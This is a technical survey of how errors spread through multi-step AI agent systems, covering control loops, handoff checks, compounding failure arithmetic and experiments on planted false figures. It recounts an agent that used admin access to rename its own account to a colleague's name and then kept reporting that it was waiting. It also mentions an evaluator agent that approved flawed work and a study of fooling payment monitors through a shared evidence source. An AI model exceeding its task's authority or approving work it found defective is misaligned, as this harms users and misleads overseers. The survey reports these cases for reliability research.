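# How errors spread in AI agents that call generative models as sub-steps

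## How agents call generative models, and how one error reaches later steps

A compound AI system combines several calls to AI models with tools, retrieval (looking up documents to add to a model's input) and ordinary code. Examples include a research assistant that searches the web, summarises what it finds and writes a report from the summaries, and a programming tool that writes code, runs the tests and revises the code. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the term to a 2024 Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research post by Matei Zaharia and colleagues. The post said that better performance came increasingly from such combinations and less from single models. *Querying Databases with Function Calling* (Shorten, Pierse and colleagues, 2025) quotes the post's definition of a system that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components",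 such as repeated model calls, retrievers or external tools.

Many compound systems contain an agent, a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs the tool calls and determines when to stop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model plus the harness, and either part can introduce a mistake.

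A generative sub-step is a call to a generative model within a larger task, and later steps use its output. A handoff is the point where one step's output passes to the next step or to another agent. An error propagates when later steps reuse a wrong state, even if its form changes. For example, a misread figure in an invoice can lead to a false sentence in a summary, then a wrong number in a program, then an incorrect payment.

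### One turn of the control loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own computer. The harness first builds a list of inputs for the model: standing instructions, definitions of the tools it may call, a description of the folders it may write to, the current working directory and the user's request. The model then returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the request and its output to the list, and sends the whole list back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a single turn.

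The tool can itself contain a generative model. It may be an image generator, a speech transcriber, a language model that summarises long documents, or another agent. The harness can treat all of these like a shell command, sending a request, receiving a result, and adding that result to the list.

Codex adds to the input list without changing earlier items until the list gets too long. Each new input starts with an exact copy of the previous one so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. Even a change of working directory is added as a new item at the end. An invented test result that enters in round 5 is therefore still in the input in rounds 6, 7 and 8, next to the true results.

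Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text for one call. When a conversation approaches a set limit, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list. In an early version, the model wrote a summary and later turns started from that. The current version uses a dedicated service that returns a condensed, partly encrypted list. Compaction is therefore itself a generative sub-step, and its output replaces the record that could have been used to correct its errors. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary that changes "not checked" to "verified".

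The closing message is also model output. It may include a claim that the agent has added a file, but the basic loop does not check whether the file exists on disk.

### Four arrangements

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes workflows, where prewritten code sets the path, from agents, where the model directs the process. Across these two categories, four arrangements matter most for how errors spread.

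In a fixed chain, each call processes the output of the one before. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, draw such systems as graphs, with an arrow wherever one module's output is another module's input. Their example of how an error spreads uses 100 questions, each with a table of 200 entries and an ID. One model call had to find the task stored under that ID, and a second call had to solve it. Every task had the form "What is X + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where the true comparison counts as 1. Gemini 1.5 Pro made no mistakes in solving, but in the worked example it extracted the wrong task, which its second call then solved correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right task but then took 10.9 to be smaller than 10.11. With Claude finding the task and Gemini solving it, the system reached perfect accuracy. These are 2024 models and a toy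 task, but in any chain a step can go wrong itself or work properly on a wrong input. Schluntz and Zhang suggest putting a "gate" between calls, a piece of code that tests an intermediate output before the next call uses it.

Codex uses the tool-calling loop, in which the model picks each step after seeing the last result. This design suits open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Anthropic warns in its guide that letting the model choose its steps raises costs and can let errors compound, and stresses the value of observations from the environment at each step. A later observation can contradict an earlier mistake, whereas a chain without gates has no such check. But a developer who does not know the sequence of steps in advance cannot place a gate after a particular step.

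An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results. Errors can enter through the instructions it sends or the reports it receives, and progress can get lost between agents. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 175 office tasks in a simulated software company. One of the systems tested was OWL RolePlay, whose main agent hands web browsing to a browsing agent. The browsing agent often ran out of steps. When the main agent delegated again with a revised plan, the browsing agent often failed to continue from where it had stopped. OWL completed 4.0% of the tasks, while a single agent using the same model, GPT-4o, completed 8.6%. The two systems differed in more than the number of agents, so the gap does not measure the effect of delegation alone.

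The generate-and-check loop pairs a call that produces something with a call or program that evaluates it and returns feedback. In March 2026 Anthropic described an app-building system by its engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran that combines this loop with a chain. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator writes the application, and an evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would. The agents communicate through files. Rajasekaran had the planner avoid technical detail, out of concern that a wrong detail in the specification would spread errors to everything built on it. The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning because in early runs it found real defects, then argued against its own findings and approved the work.

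Rajasekaran compared the system with a single agent on one prompt, which asked for a retro video game maker. The single agent's game did not respond to input. The full system's game was playable, but cost more than twenty times as much to produce. One prompt, judged by the system's own designer, is weak evidence for the size of the benefit. The results with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, are more informative, because they show that the value of a check depends on how often the step before it goes wrong. The evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks that the generator now handled reliably alone, but it still helped on tasks at the edge of the generator's ability.

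Developers also nest these arrangements. As Shorten and colleagues observe, a fixed flow can serve as one tool inside an agent's loop, and the agent then receives only the flow's final output.

### Why a wrong output looks like a right one

Generative sub-steps return prose, code, images, speech transcripts, summaries, or predictions such as sales forecasts. Ordinary software has established ways to handle a component that fails. An unresponsive service causes a timeout, a missing file raises an exception, and a value of the wrong type fails validation. The calling program reacts to these signals without assessing the content.

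Generative models seldom fail this way. They learn to produce output that resembles their training data, so their mistakes tend to be in fluent sentences or valid syntax. A transcript that has "fifteen" where the speaker said "fifty" is still valid text. Code that subtracts where it should add still compiles, and a forecast can be in the right units but far off. Developers can prevent malformed calls by forcing output to follow a grammar, but Wang and colleagues list the errors that remain, in which calls are valid but wrong.

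The next model may also miss a fault that the error handling missed. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this with six models from three families (Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen) on 24 tasks that included file handling, travel booking and share trading. Software between the agent and its tools injected one fault per run. Three kinds of fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an explicit error message. In the fourth kind, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list missing one element. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value.

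The second figure overstates how well the agents detect errors, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing had been injected. Adding a line to the prompt that asked the agents to check every result made no difference to detection, and the reasoning versions of the models had a detection rate 9.3 percentage points lower than the non-reasoning versions. Kraishan's experiment measures detection better than damage, because the layer corrupted only the returned value and left the underlying data intact. Later calls worked normally, and the final states after a corrupted value stayed within the variation between two clean runs. The wrong values also came from a tampered tool rather than a generative model, although the two look the same to the agent that reads them.

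### Fault, error and failure in one trace

Wang and colleagues apply to agents three terms that engineers of dependable computers have long used. A fault is the cause of a deviation, an error is the wrong state that the fault produces, and a failure occurs when the system does not deliver what it should. They illustrate the terms with a trace from TheAgentCompany. A trace is the full record of a run, with its messages, actions and observed results.

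In that benchmark the company's chat, file storage and code host are real open-source programs, and a second language model plays the colleagues. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague, addressed the message to Alex, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with no repository, no server and the account still under its false name. Xu and colleagues briefly mention such a shortcut in their own paper but describe the renamed account as another user's. Wang and colleagues identify it as the agent's own login.

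The fault was the agent's choice to rename an account when searching the staff directory would have been enough. This caused two errors. The company's user records now contained a false name, and the agent's history now contained the false statement that Alex Turner had received a question. Given that statement, it was reasonable for the agent to wait in each of the 81 turns that it did. The failure was the missing repository and server. The rename would also have counted as a failure even if the server had started, because the task gave the agent no authority to change user accounts.

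Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. It renamed a user, and it sent a message to the wrong person. A control on either action could have been very simple, such as a rule against editing user accounts or a check that compared the recipient with the person named in the task. Evidence of the mistake appeared twice in the agent's observations, but the agent did not react to it during the run.

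### The arithmetic of long runs

Suppose a task needs *n* steps, each step is right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step spoils the task. If the steps do not influence one another, the chance that the first two are both right is *p* × *p*, and the chance that all *n* are right is

*S* = *pⁿ*

To find the length at which success falls to some level *s*, set *pⁿ* = *s* and take logarithms of both sides. This gives *n* ln *p* = ln *s*, and so

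*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

If each step is 99% accurate, a run of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The probability of success drops to one half at about 69 steps (ln(0.5)/ln(0.99)).

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 90% | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 1 | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 10 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 105 | 693 |
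| 99.99% | 99% | 1,054 | 6,931 |

The table can also be used to estimate how much checks help. If a check catches and repairs a share *c* of all errors, and never damages a correct step, the error rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). With *p* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.9, the error rate falls to 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 99.9% accuracy per step, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. When error rates are small, the number of steps a system can complete at a given success rate is nearly proportional to one over the error rate, so removing nine errors in ten allows runs about ten times as long.

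This calculation rests on three assumptions, and experiments on agents have put all of them to the test.

Constant accuracy means that step 100 is as likely to be right as step 1. This is doubtful for agents that read their own history, because controlled experiments have found that accuracy on later steps is lower when the input includes earlier wrong outputs.

Average accuracy per step does not determine how often long runs succeed, because errors at different steps may not be independent. Runs can succeed more or less often than independence would predict. If one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step, perhaps because the model has misunderstood the task, and the other ninety-nine are flawless, accuracy per step is 99% and 99% of runs succeed at any length. If every run of 100 steps instead contains exactly one error, accuracy per step is still 99%, but no run succeeds.

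The third assumption is that there is no self-repair, so errors persist. Wang and colleagues drop this assumption in a small model with three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails for good with probability 0.05. Without recovery, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps, and half of those are contaminated. If a contaminated run returns to the clean state with probability 0.25 per step, about 60% survive, nearly all of them clean. New errors appear at the same rate in both versions, so the difference in survival is due to recovery. Wang and colleagues chose these probabilities for illustration and did not measure them.

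### Checks and saved states

A check tests an intermediate output or a proposed action before the next step can use it.

- A format check confirms that an output has the required fields and types.
- A permission rule compares each proposed action with what the task allows and blocks the rest.
- A test suite runs generated code against expected results, for those requirements that somebody wrote a test for.
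- A source check, such as a number matcher, compares a claim with the document it should come from.
- A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from the rules of the logic.
- A state check reads the environment again before an action relies on it, for example by looking up an account before a message goes out.
- A model judge is a generative model that grades another model's output, and it can handle requirements that nobody knows how to write as code.
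- A vote runs the same step several times and keeps the answer that wins.
- A stall rule ends or redirects a run that repeats itself or exceeds a limit on steps.
- Human review puts a person between a proposed action and its effect.

Ordinary code can carry out the first six checks, which makes them deterministic. They are dependable for what they test but can't detect other errors. Where a test exists for a requirement, Wang and colleagues prefer it to a model judge. Testing one version of a program doesn't check a different version that a later step releases.

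A model judge should be assessed by the share of wrong outputs it accepts, which overall accuracy can hide. If a generator is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves everything is 95% accurate but catches no errors. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same errors. They are likely to make the same mistakes when they read the same material. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Luca Zanolini of models that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors went through a source of evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% for the same level of safety.

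A saved state is a stored copy of an agent's state to which a run can return. It doesn't test for errors, so something else has to detect the error before anyone can know that the run needs to go back, and how far. A copy made after the fault preserves the error. If the fault is in the plan or the instructions, the restored run will follow them again.

Restoring a saved state also can't undo changes to anything the state doesn't store. In the renamed-account run, restoring an earlier copy of the agent's history would have removed the false statement about the message, but the account in the company's chat would have kept its new name. With payments, restoring the agent can make things worse, because it may pay again. Conventional programs guard against duplicates by attaching the same key to a request and its retry, but an agent's model writes the request afresh, and a slightly different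 request may get a different key. In UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply retried after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials.

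## A fixed chain: false figures in a four-agent financial report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a fixed chain of agents for financial analysis, planted false figures near its start and counted how many reached the final report. A hallucination is a fluent but false or unsupported statement by a model. The snowball refers to the further claims that later agents build on a false one.

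The chain has four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An analyst calculates ratios and year-on-year changes from the researcher's text, and a writer turns the analysis into a narrative of 300 to 500 words. A reviewer then checks the narrative for internal consistency but, like the analyst and the writer, does not see the filings.

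The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real filings, with answers by experts. Singh and Pawar dropped ten questions that had no numbers to alter and used a model to rewrite the other 140 as multi-part assignments. A program then changed two or three numbers per question in the researcher's output before the analyst read it, creating a total of 346 false figures. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

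### From a wrong number to an approved report

Singh and Pawar's example is Boeing's cost of goods sold, the direct cost of making what the company sells. The true figure was $63.1 billion, and the altered text gave $71.2 billion, a shift of 12.8%, which is below the 15% minimum in their rule. At this point, anyone with the filing could have caught the error by comparing the two numbers.

The analyst used the false figure to calculate a rise of 8.3% over the previous year. A reader checking that percentage would have to work out the earlier cost it implies, about $65.7 billion, and look up the costs for both years. The writer then reported that Boeing had faced "significant cost headwinds" and attributed the rise to supply chain disruptions. This explanation made the false rise easier to believe, although no agent had looked for evidence for it. The reviewer had instructions to look for contradictions,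 and the text contained none, so it approved the text as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

### Detection at each stage

Singh and Pawar applied two checks separately to every agent's output. A model judge, GPT-4o, acting as a forensic auditor, flagged suspicious claims without seeing any source. A number matcher compared the figures, with a 1% tolerance, to FinanceBench's answers and evidence and to the researcher's text from before the alteration. The agents in this experiment ran on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model.

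| Output checked | Model judge | Number matcher | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both checks dropped most when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. The judge lost 11.6 points at that step, more than half of its total loss, and the matcher lost 18.8. The reviewer's edits made little difference. In the final reports, 82 of the 346 false figures (23.7%) got past both checks.

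Some of those 82 may have been harmless. The rates are shares of all 346 figures, including any that the writer left out, which neither check can flag. In a later experiment with a different model, about 39% of the false figures were missing from the final report even without any check. Singh and Pawar's detection results do not separate omitted figures from hidden ones.

The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for the judge. A judge that flagged every sentence would detect 100% of the errors, so the 72.0% detection rate is weak evidence of how useful the judge would be in practice. The decline is more informative because the same judge read all four outputs under the same instructions.

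Better models catch more of the altered figures. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher agent's altered output to four more judges, and detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from 2026. The Qwen model caught 98.0% of the altered percentages but only 85.6% of the altered dollar amounts, because the true and altered amounts could both be plausible for a company of Boeing's size. Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling. It applies to judges that have to rely on plausibility, and the study did not test a judge that could read the filing.

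### Checks at the end and at every handoff

For their last experiment, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran it in three versions. The first had no checks. The second ran a number matcher once, after the reviewer finished. The third ran the same matcher at each of the three handoffs, and when the matcher found a wrong figure, it attached an instruction for the next agent to use a corrected one.

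| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted false figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| False figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The handoff checks caught 266 false figures. In 87 of these cases (32.7%), the false figure was removed but the next agent did not replace it with the correct one, which left a gap in the analysis. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the lower quality score. That score measured internal consistency without reference to the filings, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a number missing. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's input instead of relying on a note.

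The quality scores are also noisy. Reports with a check at the end scored 0.28 points higher than reports with no check, even though the check changed nothing in them, so the gap must come from differences between runs. Reports with handoff checks scored 0.51 points lower than those with the end check and 0.23 points lower than those with no check.

### How far the result on timing holds

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of being able to correct errors, because no agent was left to act on the end check's findings. The end check could have flagged every false figure without removing any. The fall from 60.7% to 58.4% is a difference of eight figures between two sets of runs that produced their reports in the same way. A fairer test would let the end check send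 the report back to the writer with the same notes.

Whether a final check comes too late also depends on what the system does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agents, points out that analysis of a finished run cannot prevent harm during that run. An agent that makes payments may have done damage before the check begins. A financial report does no damage until somebody relies on it, so a final check that can hold it back is still in time.

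The matcher also compared figures with reference answers, which a working system would not have. A real check would have to find the right line in the right filing. Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, tested a design closer to that situation, in which small language models compare each intermediate output with the documents retrieved at the start. On questions that need several reasoning steps, it cut error propagation by 82.1%, with a false-positive rate of 5.3%, while detectors that read only the final output cut propagation by 18.5%. This supports early checks without an answer key, although here too the final-output detectors could not stop an error earlier in the chain.

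Singh and Pawar planted every false figure right after the researcher, which also favoured an early check, since a check at that handoff could in principle catch all of them. It could not catch a later mistake, such as the analyst dividing by the wrong number. A designer therefore has to know where mistakes occur before deciding where to put the checks.

#### Why the escape rates do not multiply

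The matcher flagged 75.4% of the 346 false figures after the researcher, 51.7% after the analyst and 10.7% after the writer. Subtracting each rate from one gives the share that escaped each check: 0.246, 0.483 and 0.893. Singh and Pawar multiply these to predict how many false figures survive all the checks:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%

This assumes that the checks miss figures independently, which Singh and Pawar's results contradict. At least one check flagged 76.9% of the figures, so 23.1% passed all three, more than twice the prediction. The check after the researcher missed about 85 figures, and the two later checks caught only about 5 of them. They would have caught about 48 if the misses had been independent.

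The correlation probably arose because all three checks used the same code and reference values. Singh and Pawar mention one weakness of this kind in their measurements, where the log holds a figure as 71200 and the text has "$71.2B". A matcher that cannot convert between the two will fail at every handoff. A different kind of check might have helped more than repeating the same one twice. The correlation also undermines their forecast that a checked chain of six agents would let only 8% to 12% of false figures through, because the forecast uses the same multiplication.

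The paper compares the predicted 10.6% with the measured survival rate of 16.2% and attributes the gap to reformatted numbers. But the two percentages measure different things, because the writer may leave out a figure that passed every check, and a flagged figure can stay in the report.

#### Whether late errors are beyond recovery

Singh and Pawar also take the 10.7% after the writer as evidence that an error is very hard to recover from once it is part of a narrative. But in their first experiment, the matcher flagged 67.1% of the false figures in the reviewer's output, slightly more than in the writer's. The filings had not changed, so a check with access to the true values could still use them.

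A simpler explanation for the low rate is that it is a share of all 346 figures, only 24.6% of which were still in the text by then. Dividing by the share still present at each stage gives detection rates of roughly 78% after the researcher, 74% after the analyst and 43% after the writer. The figures left after the writer were also hard to detect, since the matcher had already missed many of them twice.

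A judge without sources finds fewer errors once other agents have reworked the text, and most of that drop happens at the first transformation. When errors enter early, the most useful check is one that compares the text with its source before that transformation and can correct the errors it finds. The check placed after the researcher agent caught nearly all the errors that any of the checks caught. These results come from a straight chain, and errors may spread differently in branching teams of agents.

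#### False alarms

Singh and Pawar report one false alarm among the 266 interventions, or 0.4%. That total matches the number of planted figures caught, so it may leave out flags on other numbers in the text, such as a correctly calculated ratio that doesn't appear in any reference answer.

Elina (2026) found far more false alarms in *Maat*, a system that also checks handoffs with ordinary code. Maat compares each handoff with a file of rules for the workflow, such as payout limits and permitted discounts, and can halt the run. Elina tested it in six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each, including insurance claims and hospital triage. In one insurance case, it stopped a payout of €1,310 where the contract allowed €810. But Elina read all 94 halts and found that 35 (37%) had stopped correct work.

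Most of these halts came from faults in the checking code. In 22 cases, stored state from earlier trials had switched the system to its strictest setting, which required a source for each value but failed to recognise the sources the agents had supplied. In 8 cases, the code treated a legitimately empty answer, such as a patient with no declared allergies, as missing data. In 4 cases, it compared a correct refusal to pay with the amount due on a valid claim. If these halts count as failed work, the checked runs score below the unchecked ones in four of the six workflows. The first version of Elina's paper reported gains in all six, partly because the scoring in three of them gave full marks for any early halt.

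### Passing fields instead of prose

A check is easier to write if the handoff keeps the information the check needs. An agent could have passed on the Boeing figure as a record with separate fields for the amount, unit, year and page of the filing, and any later agent or program could then have looked it up. Singh and Pawar did not test this alternative and leave it to future work.

Prose handoffs can lose restrictions as well as numbers. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes experiments on passing a fixed restriction, such as a missing approval that should stop the work, from one agent role to the next. Summaries could drop parts of the restriction or turn a stop into a caveat. A model auditor found no loss in 120 handoffs that passed the restriction directly, but the measured loss was 28.3% when the handoff put a deadline first.

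Named fields alone do not solve the problem. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested them with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One agent read a request with two mandatory requirements and briefed two others, and a fourth made the final decision. Without any attacker, the decision broke a requirement in 62.5% of runs with free-text handoffs and in 56.2% with JSON, a text format with named fields. Another version stored each requirement as an exact quotation plus a condition that code could test. The code checked the decision against every condition, allowed one repair if it failed, and refused to act if the repair failed too. This cut the share of decisions that broke a requirement to 14.6%.

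The system achieved this mainly by refusing to make a decision, which it did in 39.6% of runs. The share of correct decisions was 43.8%, the same as with plain JSON. The remaining violations came from the first agent, which sometimes missed or misread a requirement before the code could protect it. When Chen and colleagues supplied a correct list of requirements, the system made no violating decisions.

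With two larger models, the checked version did slightly worse than plain JSON. With gpt-oss-20b, it broke a requirement in 4 of 36 runs, compared with 1 for plain JSON. With gemma-4-12b, it did so in 6 runs, compared with 3. These counts are too small to establish a difference, but they fit the pattern in Anthropic's app-building system, where the evaluator was less necessary with a better generator.

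Chen and colleagues also tested both code and a model as the checker. The code flagged 78.7% of 61 violating decisions, and the model flagged 59.0%. These decisions came from runs with planted text meant to mislead the agents. The model also raised more false alarms.

#### A narrow output against a free loop

The case for structured output is stronger when code can do the rest of the task. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) studied chatbots for static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. The chatbots had to handle requests such as tracing how a user's input reaches a database call. The analysis tool, Joern, has its own query language, which is rare in models' training text.

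Narasimhan compared three designs. In the direct design, the model wrote the query itself. In the structured design, it filled in a short JSON form with fields such as the type of query and the start and end of the data flow, and ordinary code turned the form into a query. In the agent design, the model called analysis tools in a loop of up to ten steps before writing an answer. On Qwen 2.5 72B, a 2024 model, the structured design returned the right result in 58.3% of trials, the direct design in 43.3% and the agent design in 25.0%. The agent design used about eight times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the structured design, and it never solved a task that the structured design could not.

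The form helped most with questions about data flow, where the structured design was right in 71.4% of trials and the agent in 19.0%. The form suits these questions because it has fields for both ends of the flow. Smaller models gained little. About 35% to 47% of their attempts failed, mostly because they could not fill in the form correctly. The program can at least detect these failures, whereas a wrong query in the direct design usually ran and returned a wrong answer.

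Narasimhan suggests that errors compounded over the agent's steps. By the formula from the arithmetic of long runs, an agent with 90% accuracy per step would succeed about 60% of the time over the average 4.8 steps (0.9^4.8). A 25% success rate would require an accuracy of about 75% per step. The experiment did not measure accuracy per step, and other causes contributed, since 8 of the agent's 60 trials ran out of steps without an answer.

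The comparison also favours the structured design in some ways. Narasimhan wrote the 20 tasks, and the code that turned forms into queries covered all of them. The design could not handle a request outside the form until somebody extended it. Scoring was stricter for the agent, whose written answer had to match the tool's output, although a looser rule raised its score only to 35.0%. The result is good evidence for the structured design when outputs are narrow and developers know the possible requests in advance. It does not establish how a current model would do in an open-ended task.

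### When a report of an error counts as an error

Propagation is harder to measure when agents write freely and discuss one another's work. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten general topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. They planted no errors in these runs. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. In the chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, on a scale where 0 is best.

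This looks like the opposite of a snowball, perhaps partly because the models had different access to information. A model can produce correct facts about photosynthesis without the previous agent's help, but Singh and Pawar's reviewer had no other source for Boeing's costs.

Part of the fall comes from the choice of models. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 always went first and had the highest score of the three models, while Llama 3 70B always went third and had the lowest. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. The scores for chains ending with GPT-5.3 are still below the roughly 0.42 it scored when it went first, so the choice of models doesn't explain all of the improvement.

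The hallucination score fell, but so did factual accuracy, which slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. The hallucination score depends partly on how closely each claim resembles a list of reference facts, so an agent can lower it by deleting a true detail that is missing from the list. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35.2% of them, made 7.3% worse, deleted 11.4%, and spoiled or needlessly removed another 3.8% that had been right.

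In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) withdrew an earlier finding because of a different scoring problem. In this study, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor prepared a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. When every agent could read the others' full outputs, the measured hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which Rodrigues first interpreted as contamination spreading through the team.

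The judge had flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts. If the planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task specified Barcelona, the judge counted an error, even though the planner had identified the mistake and kept the right city. Rodrigues had three other models relabel the saved outputs, separating values that an agent asserted from values that it attributed to another source. By majority vote, 49 of the 50 relevant outputs from the planner and the advisor attributed the wrong city to another source. The remaining output gave the right city.

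The rise in asserted errors vanished. Sharing all outputs changed their rate by −0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.046 to +0.004, while the rate that also counted mentions rose by 0.200. A short calculation shows how reporting alone could produce such a rise. The judge scored six facts per output, and the wrong booking affected two of them, the city and the airport. The planner and the advisor wrote five of every eight outputs that the judge scored. If they always mentioned the wrong city and airport and never adopted them, the rate would rise by

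(2 ÷ 6) × (5 ÷ 8) = 0.208

The labels put the actual contribution from such mentions at 0.204.

The new labels also come from models, and no human has checked them yet. Some combinations of judge and prompt showed a small rise in asserted errors, and with Llama agents, 2 of 40 outputs adopted the wrong city. The prompts had asked agents to point out conflicts, but the extra mentions remained when Rodrigues removed those requests in new runs. In runs added in November 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, sharing outputs lowered the rate of asserted errors from 0.156 to 0.018 but raised the rate that also counted mentions from 0.345 to 0.573, so a judge of the original kind would have scored the improvement as a decline.

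The same problem may affect the survival figures in the financial chain. The matcher flagged 75.4% of the false figures after the researcher's step, but 70.2% of all of them were still in the analyst's text. Singh and Pawar measured survival by looking for the number in the text, so an analyst that wrote that the $71.2 billion was wrong would have counted as passing it on.

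## Errors in an agent's own history: the running-sum and restored-world experiments

In a chain, an agent can receive a wrong figure from the agent before it. An agent in a loop also reads its own earlier outputs at every step. Later steps can build on an old wrong value, and the mere presence of mistakes in the history can make the model more likely to make new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this second effect self-conditioning. Where it occurs, the compounding formula overestimates success on long runs, because accuracy per step falls as errors accumulate.

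### The running-sum task

Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The words determine every step in advance, so a wrong total means the model failed to carry out a plan it was given.

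The experiment has two main measures. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given turn. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model correctly updates its previous total in a given turn, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the model reports 60 instead of 57 and the next two words add up to −96, an answer of −36 counts as correct for the next turn. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means that the model is making new mistakes, not just carrying over old ones.

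The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing any reasoning first. With one word per turn, all but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would take 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, but they had more trouble when they also had to keep track of a total.

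### Long histories and wrong histories

Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. The history was getting longer, which is known to make models less accurate, but it was also accumulating mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers are correct, any loss of accuracy since turn 1 comes from length. Any further loss at turn 100 as the share of wrong answers rises comes from the mistakes, because the length hasn't changed.

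Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with an error-free history, and it fell further with each increase in the share of wrong answers. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

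Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of how models learn from examples in a prompt. A model produces a likely continuation of the text before it. Correct examples make a correct answer more likely, and a history of wrong totals may act as bad examples.

A later experiment found the same effect in a task where the right answer does not depend on earlier outputs. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, had models translate long DNA sequences letter by letter, swapping A with T and C with G. They then changed letters in a model's own partial answer, turning right ones wrong or wrong ones right, and had the model write a later letter again. More wrong letters made the next letter less likely to be right. Errors across the whole answer had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters,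 and adding errors lowered accuracy more than correcting them raised it. Length had a separate effect, 95% of which had appeared after about 67 letters. That estimate is less certain because they did not vary length directly.

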